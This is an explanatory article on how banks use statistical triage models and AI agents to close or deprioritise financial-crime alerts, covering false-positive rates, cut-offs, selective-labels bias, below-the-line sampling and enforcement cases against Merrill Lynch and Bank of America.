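# Human oversight and accountability when AI closes or deprioritises financial-crime alerts

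## What is a financial-crime alert, and what does it mean to close one automatically?

A financial-crime alert is a notice from a bank's monitoring system that a customer's activity may be suspicious and that someone should assess it. Most alerts have an ordinary explanation, such as a shop paying in its December takings, but at many banks staff still have to open each one to find that out. Some banks now give part of this work to software, either a statistical model or an AI agent built on a large language model, which rates the alerts and closes those that look low-risk. An alert is closed automatically when the software closes it without a person assessing it first.

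Banks run these systems because the law requires them to look for crime in their customers' accounts. Money laundering disguises criminal proceeds as lawful money, and it usually involves a bank. Almost all countries require banks to report suspicious transactions to a national authority, according to *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* by Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025). Many countries call the report a suspicious activity report (SAR), and the authority that receives it is the financial intelligence unit. US and Dutch banks must file even without proof of a crime. A US bank must generally file when it has reason to suspect a transaction of $5,000 or more, according to *Bank Secrecy Act*, a 2020 report by GAO, the audit body of the US Congress. A Dutch bank must file when it cannot reasonably exclude a risk of laundering or terrorist financing,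 according to *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a 2026 white paper by the Dutch Banking Association.

US institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2024, including 2.6 million from banks and other depository institutions, according to official figures reported by the ABA Banking Journal. Investigators also use these reports in cases other than money laundering. In GAO's survey of six federal agencies, an estimated 74% of staff who worked on drug trafficking had used bank reports, which include both SARs and routine reports of large cash transactions.

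### One alert from start to finish

Imagine a Dutch bank whose monitoring system raises 100,000 alerts a year. One of them begins when a café owner deposits €12,000 in cash, which triggers a rule that flags any cash deposit above €10,000 (an example from the Dutch Banking Association). The money is already in the account by then, because Dutch banks monitor transactions after they happen. The rule is based only on the amount of cash, not the reason for the deposit.

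Many real thresholds are less crude. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking regulator, reviewed local practice in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). The banks it examined divided customers into segments, for example by occupation or business size, and commonly used past data to set thresholds, such as a certain number of standard deviations from the mean transaction.

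From here on, people do most of the work. The US financial intelligence unit, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), divided the process into six stages in a 2020 notice about paperwork costs, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request*. A bank maintains a monitoring system, reviews the alerts, turns some of them into cases, reviews the cases, documents its decisions not to report, and files suspicious activity reports (SARs) on the rest. Banks don't have to follow this structure, and FinCEN acknowledges that real cases sometimes return to an earlier stage.

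A first-level analyst opens the café owner's alert. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes three options: the analyst can judge the activity benign, keep the customer under monitoring, or escalate. The payments network Swift describes another, referral to the in-house team that checks clients. If the owner has paid in similar sums every August, the analyst notes this and closes the alert as a false positive, meaning an alert on activity that proves to have an acceptable explanation. But if the account also shows a run of deposits just below €10,000, the analyst escalates, because this may be structuring, the splitting of cash into smaller sums to stay under a reporting limit.

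An investigator then gathers more evidence, and a senior reviewer or a committee decides whether to report. FinCEN estimated that, on average, reviewing such a case takes 20 minutes and documenting a decision not to report takes 25. Actual times vary widely. GAO found one small bank that had spent about 80 hours on each of two SARs about possible fraud involving older customers, and another that spent under two hours on each structuring report. A US bank must file its first report within 30 days of detecting the suspicious activity. The financial intelligence unit analyses the report and may pass it to the police.

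At the 11 US banks that GAO studied, monitoring and alert investigation accounted for about 83% of the cost of suspicious-activity reporting, while completing and filing the reports accounted for about 7%. A bank that wants to save money will therefore look first at the alerts that don't lead to a report.

### How many alerts prove harmless

The usual estimate is that at least nine in ten alerts are false positives. The consultancy McKinsey put the rate above 90% at most banks in *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020). In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), Eddin, Bono and colleagues, several of them employees of the software vendor Feedzai, cite a range of 95–98% from an earlier publication. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) gives "above 95%" as an industry estimate. Much of this is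 the same claim repeated from paper to paper, often by people selling a solution, so actual counts deserve more weight.

The largest count comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group. In it, 19 large US banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing over 640,000 SARs, or roughly four SARs per hundred alerts. FinCEN pointed out that the alert count covered only money laundering while the SAR count included fraud, which makes the ratio look higher than it was. But several alerts can end up in a single SAR, which makes it look lower.

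GAO, which has no product to sell or members to represent, gives a much starker example. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs, about 0.1% of the alerts. This example covers only one small bank. Eddin and colleagues also used data from a single, unnamed bank, with about half a million alerted transfers. Fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts in that data had been part of a SAR.

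The share also depends heavily on the line of business. A survey by the consultancy EY (2018) in Europe, the Middle East, India and Africa found that 14% of alerts in retail banking ended in a SAR, against 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in financial markets. Data errors caused 15% of the corporate banking alerts. Narrowly targeted monitoring can have a much higher yield. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports a yield of 89% on live alerts for a system that finds money mules (people who let criminals move funds through their accounts), and 61% for the rules used for comparison. The 95% figure is therefore reasonable for broad rule-based monitoring at a large bank, but rates for particular kinds of alert can be very different.

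These figures almost always count an alert as harmless if it wasn't reported, so they don't measure innocence. Many unreported alerts are not trivial. In EY's wealth-management figures, 1% of alerts became SARs, but another 14% had been worth investigating. The Dutch Banking Association concedes that the field has no gold standard for labelling past cases and that some that deserved investigation may have gone undetected. A SAR itself records only a suspicion. The Bank Policy Institute's members heard back from law enforcement on a median of 4% of their SARs, and McKinsey claims that nobody acts on 80–90% of SARs. According to a more favourable FinCEN figure in GAO's report, law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs. These figures can all be true, since an agency may read or even use a report without ever contacting the bank.

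### Closing, and four practices that resemble it

Automatic closure has several names. HKMA calls the alerts "auto-discounted", Eddin and colleagues write of suppression, and the Dutch Banking Association writes of noise reduction. In each case, a rule raises an alert, a model scores it, and software closes it before anyone sees it if the score is below a set limit. Someone may review it afterwards. The Hong Kong bank in HKMA's example checks a sample of its discounted alerts and tracks the percentage discounted in error. In *The third era of alert adjudication*, the research firm Chartis Research and Silent Eight, a vendor of competing technology, warn that score-based suppression can close alerts that should have been treated as high-risk. Silent Eight has a commercial interest in that warning, but any cut-off on an imperfect score will have this effect.

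Raising a rule's threshold saves similar work one step earlier. If the bank moves its cash limit from €10,000 to €15,000, the café owner's deposit produces no alert and nobody sees it. The bank also has no closed alert to re-examine later, only the transaction among millions of others. *Key Supervisory Findings on Transaction Monitoring* (2023), from Malta's Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit, gives an example of a limit set too high. A customer made transactions of €300,000 to €1 million within 14 days, but the bank's rule required a 14-day total of €5 million to produce an alert.

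Pausing an alert means setting it aside until new activity appears on the account. Analysts who worked with the money-mule system described a similar practice, in which they could place high-risk alerts involving little money under internal monitoring for a few weeks, because such accounts often became fraudulent within that time. Those analysts had already seen the alerts they set aside. When software pauses an alert, a person sees it only if new activity follows, so if none does, the alert has in effect been closed.

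Ranking, also called deprioritisation, keeps every alert open but puts those with low scores at the bottom of the queue. Whether a person sees a given alert then depends on staffing. If the imagined bank receives 100,000 alerts a year and can review 80,000, the bottom 20,000 wait, and next year's high-scoring alerts go ahead of them. A fifth of the alerts can therefore go unread even though nobody decided to close them, and the bank can still truthfully say that its software closes none.

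Finally, the software may just recommend closure, perhaps with a written summary of the evidence, and leave the decision to an analyst. A person then sees every alert, though an analyst who approves several hundred recommendations a day may review each one too briefly to add much. This still differs formally from closure by software, because a named employee made each decision and could have decided otherwise.

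### Why a mistaken closure is quiet

A bank that wrongly suspects a customer will often hear about it, because a customer who is questioned about a deposit or loses an account can object. The Dutch Banking Association lists unnecessary contact with clients among the known risks of monitoring models and suggests that banks consider complaint procedures. Objections won't catch every mistake, because SARs are confidential and a customer may never learn of one. But more people inside the bank also review a mistaken suspicion, and any of them can drop it.

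A wrongly closed alert does not go on to a later stage where someone might catch the mistake. The launderer will not complain, and the victims, such as a pensioner who sent savings to a fraudster's account, often bank elsewhere and don't know there was an alert. A bank that counts complaints will therefore learn where it was too suspicious, but will find very few of the alerts it was wrong to close. It also can't take silence from the authorities as a sign that it was right to close an alert, because banks usually hear nothing more even after they file a SAR, according to the American Bankers Association. GAO traced part of this problem to law enforcement agencies, which largely do not record how they use the reports, so FinCEN cannot give banks full feedback, as American Banker reported in *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. Some mistakes do surface through a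 police inquiry or a later alert on the same account, but this may happen long after the money has gone.

### Putting numbers on the errors

If 5,000 of the 100,000 yearly alerts at the bank described earlier deserve investigation, the other 95,000 are false positives. If 42% of those 5,000 ended in a SAR (the rate for investigated cases that FinCEN took from the Bank Policy Institute's study), the bank would file 2,100 reports. The false-positive rate would then be about 98% if every unreported alert counted as false, but 95% if only alerts that didn't deserve investigation counted.

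Now let software close half of the alerts, and suppose that it makes 500 mistakes.

| | Closed by software | Kept open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve investigation | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Have an acceptable explanation | 49,500 | 45,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The 500 wrongly closed alerts are those that a competent investigator would have escalated or reported after a full investigation. Recall is the share of alerts worth investigating that the system keeps open, here 4,500 out of 5,000, or 90%. The miss rate among closed alerts is the share of closures that were wrong, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. The bank can therefore report that 99% of its closures were correct, even though the same 500 errors make up one in ten of the alerts worth investigating.

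The two measures are tied together by the number of closures:

recall = 1 − (miss rate × alerts closed) ÷ alerts worth investigating

Suppose 5,000 of a bank's 100,000 alerts matter. At a miss rate of 1% (the share of closures that are wrong), closing 20,000 alerts loses 200 that matter and leaves recall at 96%, while closing 80,000 loses 800 and reduces recall to 84%. A low miss rate is also less impressive when so few alerts matter. If the bank closed 50,000 alerts at random, about 2,500 closures would be wrong, a miss rate of 5%. If it closed all 100,000, 95% of closures would still be correct, but recall would be zero.

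Writers use "false positive rate" in two senses, sometimes within one paper, as Eddin and colleagues do. In industry, it means the share of alerts that are false, which at this bank falls from 95% of all alerts to 91% of those kept open. In statistics, it means the share of harmless alerts that the system keeps open, here 45,500 out of 95,000, or 48%.

Recall in this sense covers only alerts. The table omits any crime that fell below every threshold, so a bank can improve its recall by raising a threshold so that the difficult alerts are never generated. A real bank also does not have the whole table. It knows the totals in the bottom row, and it has a fair idea of the middle column once its analysts have worked through the open alerts. It does not know the split between 500 and 49,500 until someone investigates alerts that the software has closed.

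## How does software choose which alerts to close or put last?

A bank that has run monitoring rules for years has a large archive of alerts and records of how its analysts handled them. A triage model is a statistical model that uses this archive to score how likely a new alert is to prove suspicious. Software can then close the alerts with low scores. The Dutch Banking Association describes this design in a white paper and notes that the model needs enough reviewed alerts with known outcomes.

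The model scores only alerts that a rule has already raised, so it can remove alerts from the analysts' queue but can't add any. Banks can also use learned models one step earlier, to score every customer and raise the alerts.

### From past alerts to a score

Developers at the imagined Dutch bank with 100,000 alerts a year (all its numbers are invented) begin by describing every past alert with the same list of measurements, called features. For the café owner's €12,000 deposit, these might include the cash paid in over the last three months, the ratio of this August's cash to last August's, and the number of people who sent money to the account. Features can also be facts about the customer, such as holding political office or having had bad press. Some count in the customer's favour, and the Dutch Banking Association mentions payments to government agencies and a stable history. It advises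 developers to ask analysts which records they look at and how they interpret them.

Each feature has to describe the account as it stood when the alert came in. If the developers include something that happened later, such as a block on the account, the model will look far more accurate in testing than it can be in use.

Every past alert also needs a label, the outcome the model should predict, such as "SAR filed". During training, the program searches for combinations of features that tended to go with that label. One common method, gradient boosting, builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree consists of a few yes-or-no questions (did the account take in more than €30,000 in cash this quarter?) and adds points to an alert's score or subtracts them, depending on the answers. The program fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier trees, and a formula turns the total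 score into a probability.

A simplified calculation shows how evidence changes the probability that an alert deserves investigation. In the archive, 5 alerts in 100 deserved it, so the odds start at 1 to 19. Suppose heavy use of cash doubles the odds and similar deposits every August divide them by four. The café owner's alert then has odds of 1 to 38, a probability of about 2.6%. Now suppose the August pattern is missing and the account has a run of deposits just below €10,000, which multiplies the odds by seven. The odds are then 14 to 19, a probability of about 42%. Boosted trees don't give each feature a fixed multiplier, because they use features in combination, so heavy use of cash may barely change the odds for a café but raise them a lot for a software consultant.

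The developers must test the model on alerts that were not used in training. The Dutch Banking Association recommends three separate data sets: one to train the model, one to choose its settings, and one kept aside for the final test. All of a client's records should go into the same set. If the café owner has caused twelve harmless alerts and eleven of them are in the training data, the model may get the twelfth right because it has in effect memorised the account.

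Developers often summarise the test result with AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen suspicious case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The Dutch Banking Association warns that this number can be deceptively high when suspicious cases are rare. It prefers a measure based on recall and precision (the share of flagged cases that deserve investigation), and it wants banks to report recall and precision at the cut-off they use. The figures at the cut-off matter most for closing alerts, because a model can rank alerts well overall and still do badly among the low-scoring ones, which are the ones that get closed.

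### The choice of label

The Dutch Banking Association lists three outcomes that banks use as labels: an analyst escalated the alert, the bank filed a SAR, or the bank ended the relationship with the client. The association cautions that a label from a later stage isn't necessarily more accurate or more useful.

An escalation may reflect no more than a first-level analyst's brief look, and nervous analysts escalate more than confident ones. SARs have usually had more scrutiny, but there are fewer of them and they arrive later. Whether a bank drops a client can depend on how much revenue the client brings in. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), an article on a US enforcement action, says the bank softened its compliance staff's recommendations to drop a customer, putting revenue first. A model trained on client removals would have treated that customer as acceptable.

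The choice of label also changes which alerts the software closes. At the imagined bank, 5,000 alerts a year deserve investigation but only 2,100 end in a SAR. If the developers use "SAR filed" as the label, the other 2,900 go into the training data as harmless. The model will tend to give similar alerts lower scores, and the software will close more of them, although an investigation might have led the bank to watch the customer more closely. If the label is "escalated", those 2,900 count as worth investigating, and the bank has to keep more alerts open.

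Whichever label the developers choose, the model predicts what the bank's staff would have decided, which may differ from whether a crime took place. Suppose analysts closed alerts about trade payments for years because they had no time to read the invoices. The archive lists those alerts as harmless, and a model trained on it will close similar ones. Testing won't reveal the problem, because the test data contain the same mistakes. A bank can therefore measure 95% recall and still miss much of one kind of crime.

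Using the model also skews the labels available to train the next version. Analysts record no outcome for alerts that the software closes, so the next version learns mainly from alerts that the current version kept open, unless the bank has people investigate some of the closed ones.

Sometimes the law changes what a label means. Dutch banks still report "unusual" activity in 2026, but under new EU rules they will switch to reporting "suspicious" activity in July 2027. The Dutch Banking Association expects the same methods to work for both. That may be right, but for a while the banks will be using old reports of unusual activity to predict reports of suspicious activity.

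### A test on one bank's data

Eddin and colleagues published a detailed test of a triage model in 2021. Their data covered about a year of alerted transfers between 400,000 accounts. They trained the model on the oldest 60%, used the next 10% to choose between versions, and tested on the most recent 30%. This imitates real use, where a model always scores alerts newer than its training data.

They first computed about 400 features from each account's own transfers, such as the total, average and largest amounts over periods from one day to two months, and selected the 100 or so that helped most. They then trained 50 models and compared the share of suspicious accounts each one kept when it removed 80% of the false positives. The best, a gradient-boosting model, kept nearly 80%. A bank using it this way would therefore also have removed about one in five suspicious accounts.

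The larger improvement came from looking at who pays whom. Eddin and colleagues drew a network in which each account is a point and each transfer an arrow. They guessed that suspicious accounts deal with more counterparties, so they counted each account's counterparties and its counterparties' counterparties. Adding these counts to the original model raised recall by 11.6 percentage points. They also used random walks, in which the program starts at the account in question, follows randomly chosen transfers from one account to the next, and records how often, and after how many steps, it reaches an account already known to be suspicious. Adding only the random-walk features to the original model raised recall by 13.4 points, and adding both sets raised it by 15.5, to about 95%.

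However, the researchers acknowledge that the random walks relied on an unrealistic assumption. The walks used the correct label of every account up to the previous day, but real investigations take weeks. When the researchers allowed for a seven-day delay and filled the gap with the model's own guesses, the gain from the walks fell to 6.4 points at best, and the walks added nothing to what the counterparty counts could do alone. A bank could therefore hope to reproduce only the result from the counts, which removed 80% of the false positives with a recall of a little over 90%.

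At the imagined bank, a recall of 90% at that setting would mean closing 76,500 alerts, 500 of them wrongly, and leaving 23,500 for the analysts. The study used one bank's past data, and no bank closed any alerts based on these scores. The labels were also rough. When a SAR mentioned a transfer, the researchers marked the accounts on both sides of it as suspicious for that day, which could include an innocent payer. Because this method always produces connected pairs of suspicious accounts, it may also have made the network features look more useful than they would be with better labels.

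In Eddin and colleagues' design, a simple rule raises every alert. They argue that the design therefore sacrifices no explainability, which is only partly right, because the rule explains why an alert exists but gives no reason to close it.

### Where to put the cut-off

Software can't use a score to close alerts until the bank picks a cut-off. The table shows four possible cut-offs for the imagined bank, with invented results from a model weaker than the one in the 2021 study. As before, 5,000 of the 100,000 alerts deserve investigation.

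| Alerts closed | Wrongly closed | Recall | Errors among the alerts added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 | 99.6% | 20 in 20,000 (0.1%) |
| 40,000 | 200 | 96% | 180 in 20,000 (0.9%) |
| 50,000 | 500 | 90% | 300 in 10,000 (3%) |
| 60,000 | 900 | 82% | 400 in 10,000 (4%) |

The first 20,000 closures lose almost no alerts that matter. The next 20,000 lose 180 and the 20,000 after that lose 700, though each batch saves the same amount of work. In the last column, 4% of the final 10,000 alerts deserve investigation, hardly better than the 5% the bank would get by closing alerts at random. The café owner's alert, with a probability of 2.6%, would plausibly stay open if the bank closed 40,000 alerts and be closed if it closed 50,000.

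A cut-off also puts an implicit price on a miss. Suppose that a review costs *c*, that a missed alert costs *L*, and that the alert has probability *p* of deserving investigation. Closing it saves money on average if

*p* × *L* < *c*, or *p* < *c* ÷ *L*

If a review costs €50 and the bank closes every alert with less than a 2.5% probability of deserving investigation, it is acting as though closing an alert that did deserve investigation costs €2,000. The bank may never have chosen that figure and would struggle to defend it, because much of the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. The calculation works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 25 in 1,000 alerts with a score of 2.5% deserve investigation.

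The Dutch Banking Association wants banks to weigh their risk appetite, the supervisors' expectations and the capacity of their investigation teams, and to document the reasoning. It gives 95% as an example of a recall target. With that target, the imagined bank could close a little over 40,000 alerts, 250 of them wrongly.

A model can meet an overall recall target and still miss a whole type of crime, because recall counts all misses equally. If 100 of the 5,000 alerts that matter concern human trafficking, the model could miss all 100 and still achieve 98% recall. The Dutch Banking Association therefore asks banks to check each type of risk separately. It also describes training a small model for each risk, each with its own threshold, which makes these checks easier. However, separate models are poor at spotting combinations, such as structured cash deposits followed by transfers to a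 high-risk country.

### When a low rank amounts to closure

If a bank ranks its alerts instead of closing them but has too few staff to review them all, the staffing level determines how far down the ranking an alert can be and still get reviewed.

Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive each working day and the staff can handle 800. On the first day they leave the 200 with the lowest scores. The next day, about 800 of the 1,000 new alerts score higher than those 200, so the staff leave them again, along with another 200. After 30 working days, 6,000 unopened alerts are waiting, and if the mix of alerts stays the same, nobody will ever open them. The cut-off score also depends on staffing. If the team shrinks and can handle only 700 alerts a day, the bottom 30% go unread.

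If the same staff reviewed the oldest alerts first, they would also have 6,000 waiting after 30 days, which is seven and a half days' work. Every alert would still get its turn, but later and later as the backlog grew. Ranking by score is usually the better use of limited time, but it puts the whole delay on the alerts with low scores.

Reporting deadlines complicate this. A US bank's 30-day limit for filing its first report runs from detection, and the oldest alerts in the pile, at 30 working days or about six calendar weeks, are already older than that. For a single alert, a bank could argue with some justification that it hasn't detected anything because nobody has read the alert. That argument gets weaker once the bank has evidence about the pile as a whole.

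*In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2026), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how the brokerage relied on software run by its parent, Bank of America. The software combined related alerts into groups and gave each group a risk score. Groups with 20 points or more went to investigators. The rest stayed in the system, where new activity could raise their score, but after 13 months the software "retired" any alert whose group had still not reached 20 points. The alerts came from employees as well as automated monitoring, so in principle the software could retire an employee's written suspicion before anyone read it.

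Merrill and its parent regularly had people examine samples of the groups below 20. From at least April 2020, these samples showed that certain groups would lead to SARs if someone investigated them, in some cases more often than groups above the threshold. The companies left the threshold unchanged until December 2023. The SEC concluded that Merrill had known, suspected or had reason to suspect that some of the uninvestigated groups would lead to SARs, which is close to the wording that triggers the duty to report. The unreported activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars and included cash deposits that looked structured and transactions by customers who had already been the subject of SARs. Merrill settled without admitting the findings and paid $7.5 million.

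The order doesn't describe the score as a learned model, and a points system may well have been cruder than one. But the case shows that a ranking can look orderly overall and still be wrong in places. If some groups below the threshold yield more reports than groups above it, the score is ranking them in the wrong order, and lowering the threshold only partly fixes the problem.

In October 2026, US authorities imposed penalties of more than $1.2 billion on Bank of America. Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the bank had filed no SAR for between 18% and 44% of potentially suspicious activity. According to the summary, this happened because the automated system failed to create cases and there were too few investigators for the cases it did create. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, had identified both weaknesses in an earlier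 order (OCC, 2024).

The two weaknesses were connected, since the bank didn't have to staff cases that the system didn't create. Legal 500 reports that the bank presented a 2021 adjustment of its risk weights as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of SARs, although its own validation reports had repeatedly flagged the problem. When it finally lowered the thresholds, it expected to need about 750 more people. According to *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026), UA.News' press summary of the US financial intelligence unit's order, the new settings were expected to add about 16,000 investigations a month, and they turned up nearly 8,900 missed reports covering some $4 billion. The expected increase works out to about one extra investigation per new employee per working day.

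These cases limit how far banks can rely on the Dutch Banking Association's advice that they may legitimately consider capacity. A bank can reasonably let its least promising alerts wait when it is short of staff. It is in a much worse position if its own tests have shown that the alerts it left waiting are promising. A bank can also be penalised for an ordinary backlog that involves no scoring. Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*, another law firm's summary, describes a case in which chronic understaffing at the bank Shinhan contributed to a sizable alert backlog and late SARs.

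### AI agents that investigate the alert

A bank with too few investigators may want software that can investigate alerts. A triage model turns a fixed list of features into one number, whereas an AI agent uses its language model to gather evidence in steps, and what it looks up next can depend on what it has just found.

For the café owner's deposit, the language model might first write a request for the last two years of cash deposits. Ordinary software runs the query and returns the result. The bank's written procedure requires the agent to compare the deposit with earlier seasons and look for sums just below €10,000, so it does both. It might then request the customer's file to check the café's expected turnover. Finally, it writes a summary, a reason and a decision, for example to close the alert because the owner pays in similar takings every August.

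An agent of this kind can use material that nobody has turned into a feature, such as a branch employee's note. It can also start work without thousands of labelled alerts, although the bank still needs some to check it. But it has no natural cut-off. A bank that wants fewer misses from a triage model can lower the limit from 2% to 1% and calculate the extra work from past scores. With an agent, the bank makes much of that choice through the wording of the instructions. An agent told to "close if there is a plausible explanation" will close more alerts than one told to "close if documents support the explanation", but the bank has to run both versions to find out how many more. The agent's written reason may also be convincing without reliably explaining why it reached its decision.

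The two kinds of software can work together. The Dutch Banking Association's overview of monitoring places semi-automatic case handling after the triage model, so a bank could use a statistical model to close the lowest-scoring alerts and give the rest to an agent.

Two products announced in 2026 give their AI agents different powers. The British bank Starling has deployed an agent that investigates an alert, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to the trade publication The Paypers (2026). The agent runs inside the bank's core system and has direct access to data on customers' past behaviour. At that speed, handling one alert at a time, it could get through the 1,000 daily alerts in the queue example in under five hours. The extent of human review is not public, so "decision" could mean that the alert is closed or that an employee still has to agree. It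 is also not public whether Starling built the underlying language model or how many alerts the agent handles.

The seventeen-second claim covers the agent's speed but not how often it is right. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, fined Starling nearly £29 million, mainly over its screening of customers against sanctions lists, after its controls had failed to keep up with growth from 43,000 customers to 3.6 million. According to The Paypers, one of the failings was that the bank had no formal method for testing and calibrating its screening systems. Sanctions screening is separate from investigating alerts, so this is not evidence against the new agent, but it is a reason to want figures on the agent's accuracy.

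The American technology company FIS takes a more restrictive approach with its agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models and went on sale to US banks in October 2026. FIS (2026) states that everything the agent produces is a recommendation and that no case can close without an analyst's explicit confirmation. Each statement in the agent's summary links to the record it came from, and the system logs both the recommendation and the analyst's final decision. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the agent and is now deploying it, promises that human investigators will keep full authority over decisions, including whether to file a SAR.

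FIS forecasts that the agent will cut the time Amalgamated spends on first-level alert review by more than 90%, on deeper investigations by about 98%, and on writing SARs by more than 80%. The bank calculated these figures by comparing its current way of working with what it expects the agent to do, and The Paypers (2026) notes in a second report that they are not measurements from live use. FIS had been even less precise in its May 2026 announcement, where it promised to shorten investigations "from days to minutes" in one place and "from hours to minutes" in another.

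If the forecasts hold, the contrast with Starling also becomes less sharp. For a deeper investigation that takes five hours today, a 98% cut would leave the analyst six minutes to read the agent's summary, open the linked records that seem important, and decide whether to confirm the agent's recommendation. That may be enough for a seasonal café, but for a company with forty counterparties in several countries, the analyst would have to take most of the agent's work on trust. FIS's announcement includes no figure for how often the agent recommends closing a case that an investigator would have reported.

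## How can a bank find out what it has wrongly closed?

Suppose the imagined bank picks the cut-off that closes 40,000 of its 100,000 yearly alerts. In the invented results given earlier, 200 of those closures are wrong, but the bank doesn't know that. Its analysts work through the other 60,000 alerts and find 4,800 that deserve investigation, so the bank knows its precision is 8%. To calculate recall, it would also need to know how many alerts the software wrongly closed, which it can't find out without investigating closed alerts. The Dutch Banking Association therefore warns that banks can usually measure only precision directly once a model is in use, and must estimate recall.

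Computer scientists call this the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases ever get a label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would have come back for the hearing only if the judge releases him, and released defendants aren't a random sample of all defendants. Medical statisticians call a closely related problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive, they rarely discover the patients the first test missed, so the first test looks better at catching disease than it is.

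Nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but a bank can reopen a closed alert and investigate it. Investigation costs money, so a bank may prefer to estimate what it would find. Lenders similarly estimate whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid, a practice they call reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions of it. A bank could plot the share of alerts worth investigating at each score above the cut-off and extend the curve to the scores below.

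This works if risk keeps falling smoothly as the score falls. It fails for a type of crime the model doesn't detect, because those alerts get low scores however serious they are, and they can't be seen in the curve above the cut-off. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that other standard corrections also often fail. A common one gives extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but if software closes every alert below a fixed score, there are no labelled cases in that range to weight.

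### How retraining can entrench a blind spot

The missing labels do more damage when the bank trains the next version of its model. Suppose 400 of the yearly alerts concern trade invoices and 40 of them deserve investigation. The current model closes 380, including 36 of those 40. If the developers count closed alerts as harmless, the new training data will show only 4 of the 400 invoice alerts as worth investigating, which is 1% instead of the true 10%. If they leave the closed alerts out, the new version will learn from only 20 invoice alerts, which probably stayed open because of another warning sign, such as cash. Either way, the new version will learn very little about laundering through invoices that look ordinary.

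*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of how retraining can strengthen a model's bias. Every case is positive, nine in ten are of type A, and the rest are of type B. The model has a single setting, which determines how much higher it scores B than A. If every case were labelled, training would set this difference to zero. But if the model initially favours B even slightly, it accepts only B cases and gets labels only for them. All those labels are positive, so the retrained model favours B as strongly as its setting allows and continues to reject every A.

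The example is deliberately extreme, and a real model with hundreds of features has more chances to get the answer right. But the example's population never changes and every label is correct, so neither fresh data nor careful labelling would have prevented the error. Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming a range for the unknown risk of each unlabelled case and training the model against the worst case in that range. They prove that this limits how far the model can be from the one that full labels would produce. The distance shrinks as more cases are labelled and as the assumed ranges narrow. A bank that investigates some of its closed alerts gets more labels and can assume narrower ranges.

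### Sampling below the line

In below-the-line sampling, people investigate a sample of the cases that scored too low for review. The Dutch Banking Association reports that when models close obvious false positives, both the business side of the bank and its separate risk and compliance teams carry out random checks.

Suppose the imagined bank draws 300 of its 40,000 closures at random, investigates them and finds nothing suspicious. If the true miss rate among closed alerts is *m*, the chance that a random sample of *n* closures comes back clean is

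(1 − *m*)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1% and a sample of 300, this is about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the bank can therefore rule out miss rates above about 1%, because a clean sample would then have been very unlikely. There is a simple approximation for this upper bound:

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same formula, known as the rule of three, to surgeons who had seen no complications in their first patients. It applies to samples of more than about 30. For the bank it gives 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, so up to 400 of the 40,000 closures may be wrong even though the sample contained no wrong closures.

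The bank has actually closed 200 alerts wrongly, a miss rate of 0.5%. A random sample of 300 closed alerts would still contain no wrongly closed alerts about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). If the bank draws a new sample every quarter, it has a 63% chance of finding no misses in at least one quarter of the year. A manager who showed the board only the best quarter would therefore usually be able to report no misses, so the bank should fix the sample size in advance and report all four results.

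| Clean reviews | Highest plausible miss rate | Wrong closures this allows, out of 40,000 | The same if reviewers spot 80% of suspicious cases | Chance of a clean sample if 200 closures are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 400 | 500 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 | 150 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 | 50 | almost nil |

The bank needs about 3,000 clean reviews to bring the bound down to 0.1%. The US financial intelligence unit estimates that it takes 45 minutes to review a case and document a decision not to report it. At that rate, 3,000 reviews would take 2,250 hours, which is more than most full-time employees work in a year but far less than reviewing all 40,000 would take.

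The bank can turn the bound into a statement about recall by combining it with the 4,800 good alerts its analysts found:

lowest plausible recall ≈ 4,800 ÷ (4,800 + highest plausible number of wrong closures)

Recall is really 96%, but it could be as low as 92% if up to 400 closures may be wrong. If the bank's target is 95%, it can't conclude from the clean sample that it has met it. It would need about 475 reviews in a row without an error, and with 200 wrong closures the chance of that is only about 9%. It will more probably find a few errors and need a larger sample.

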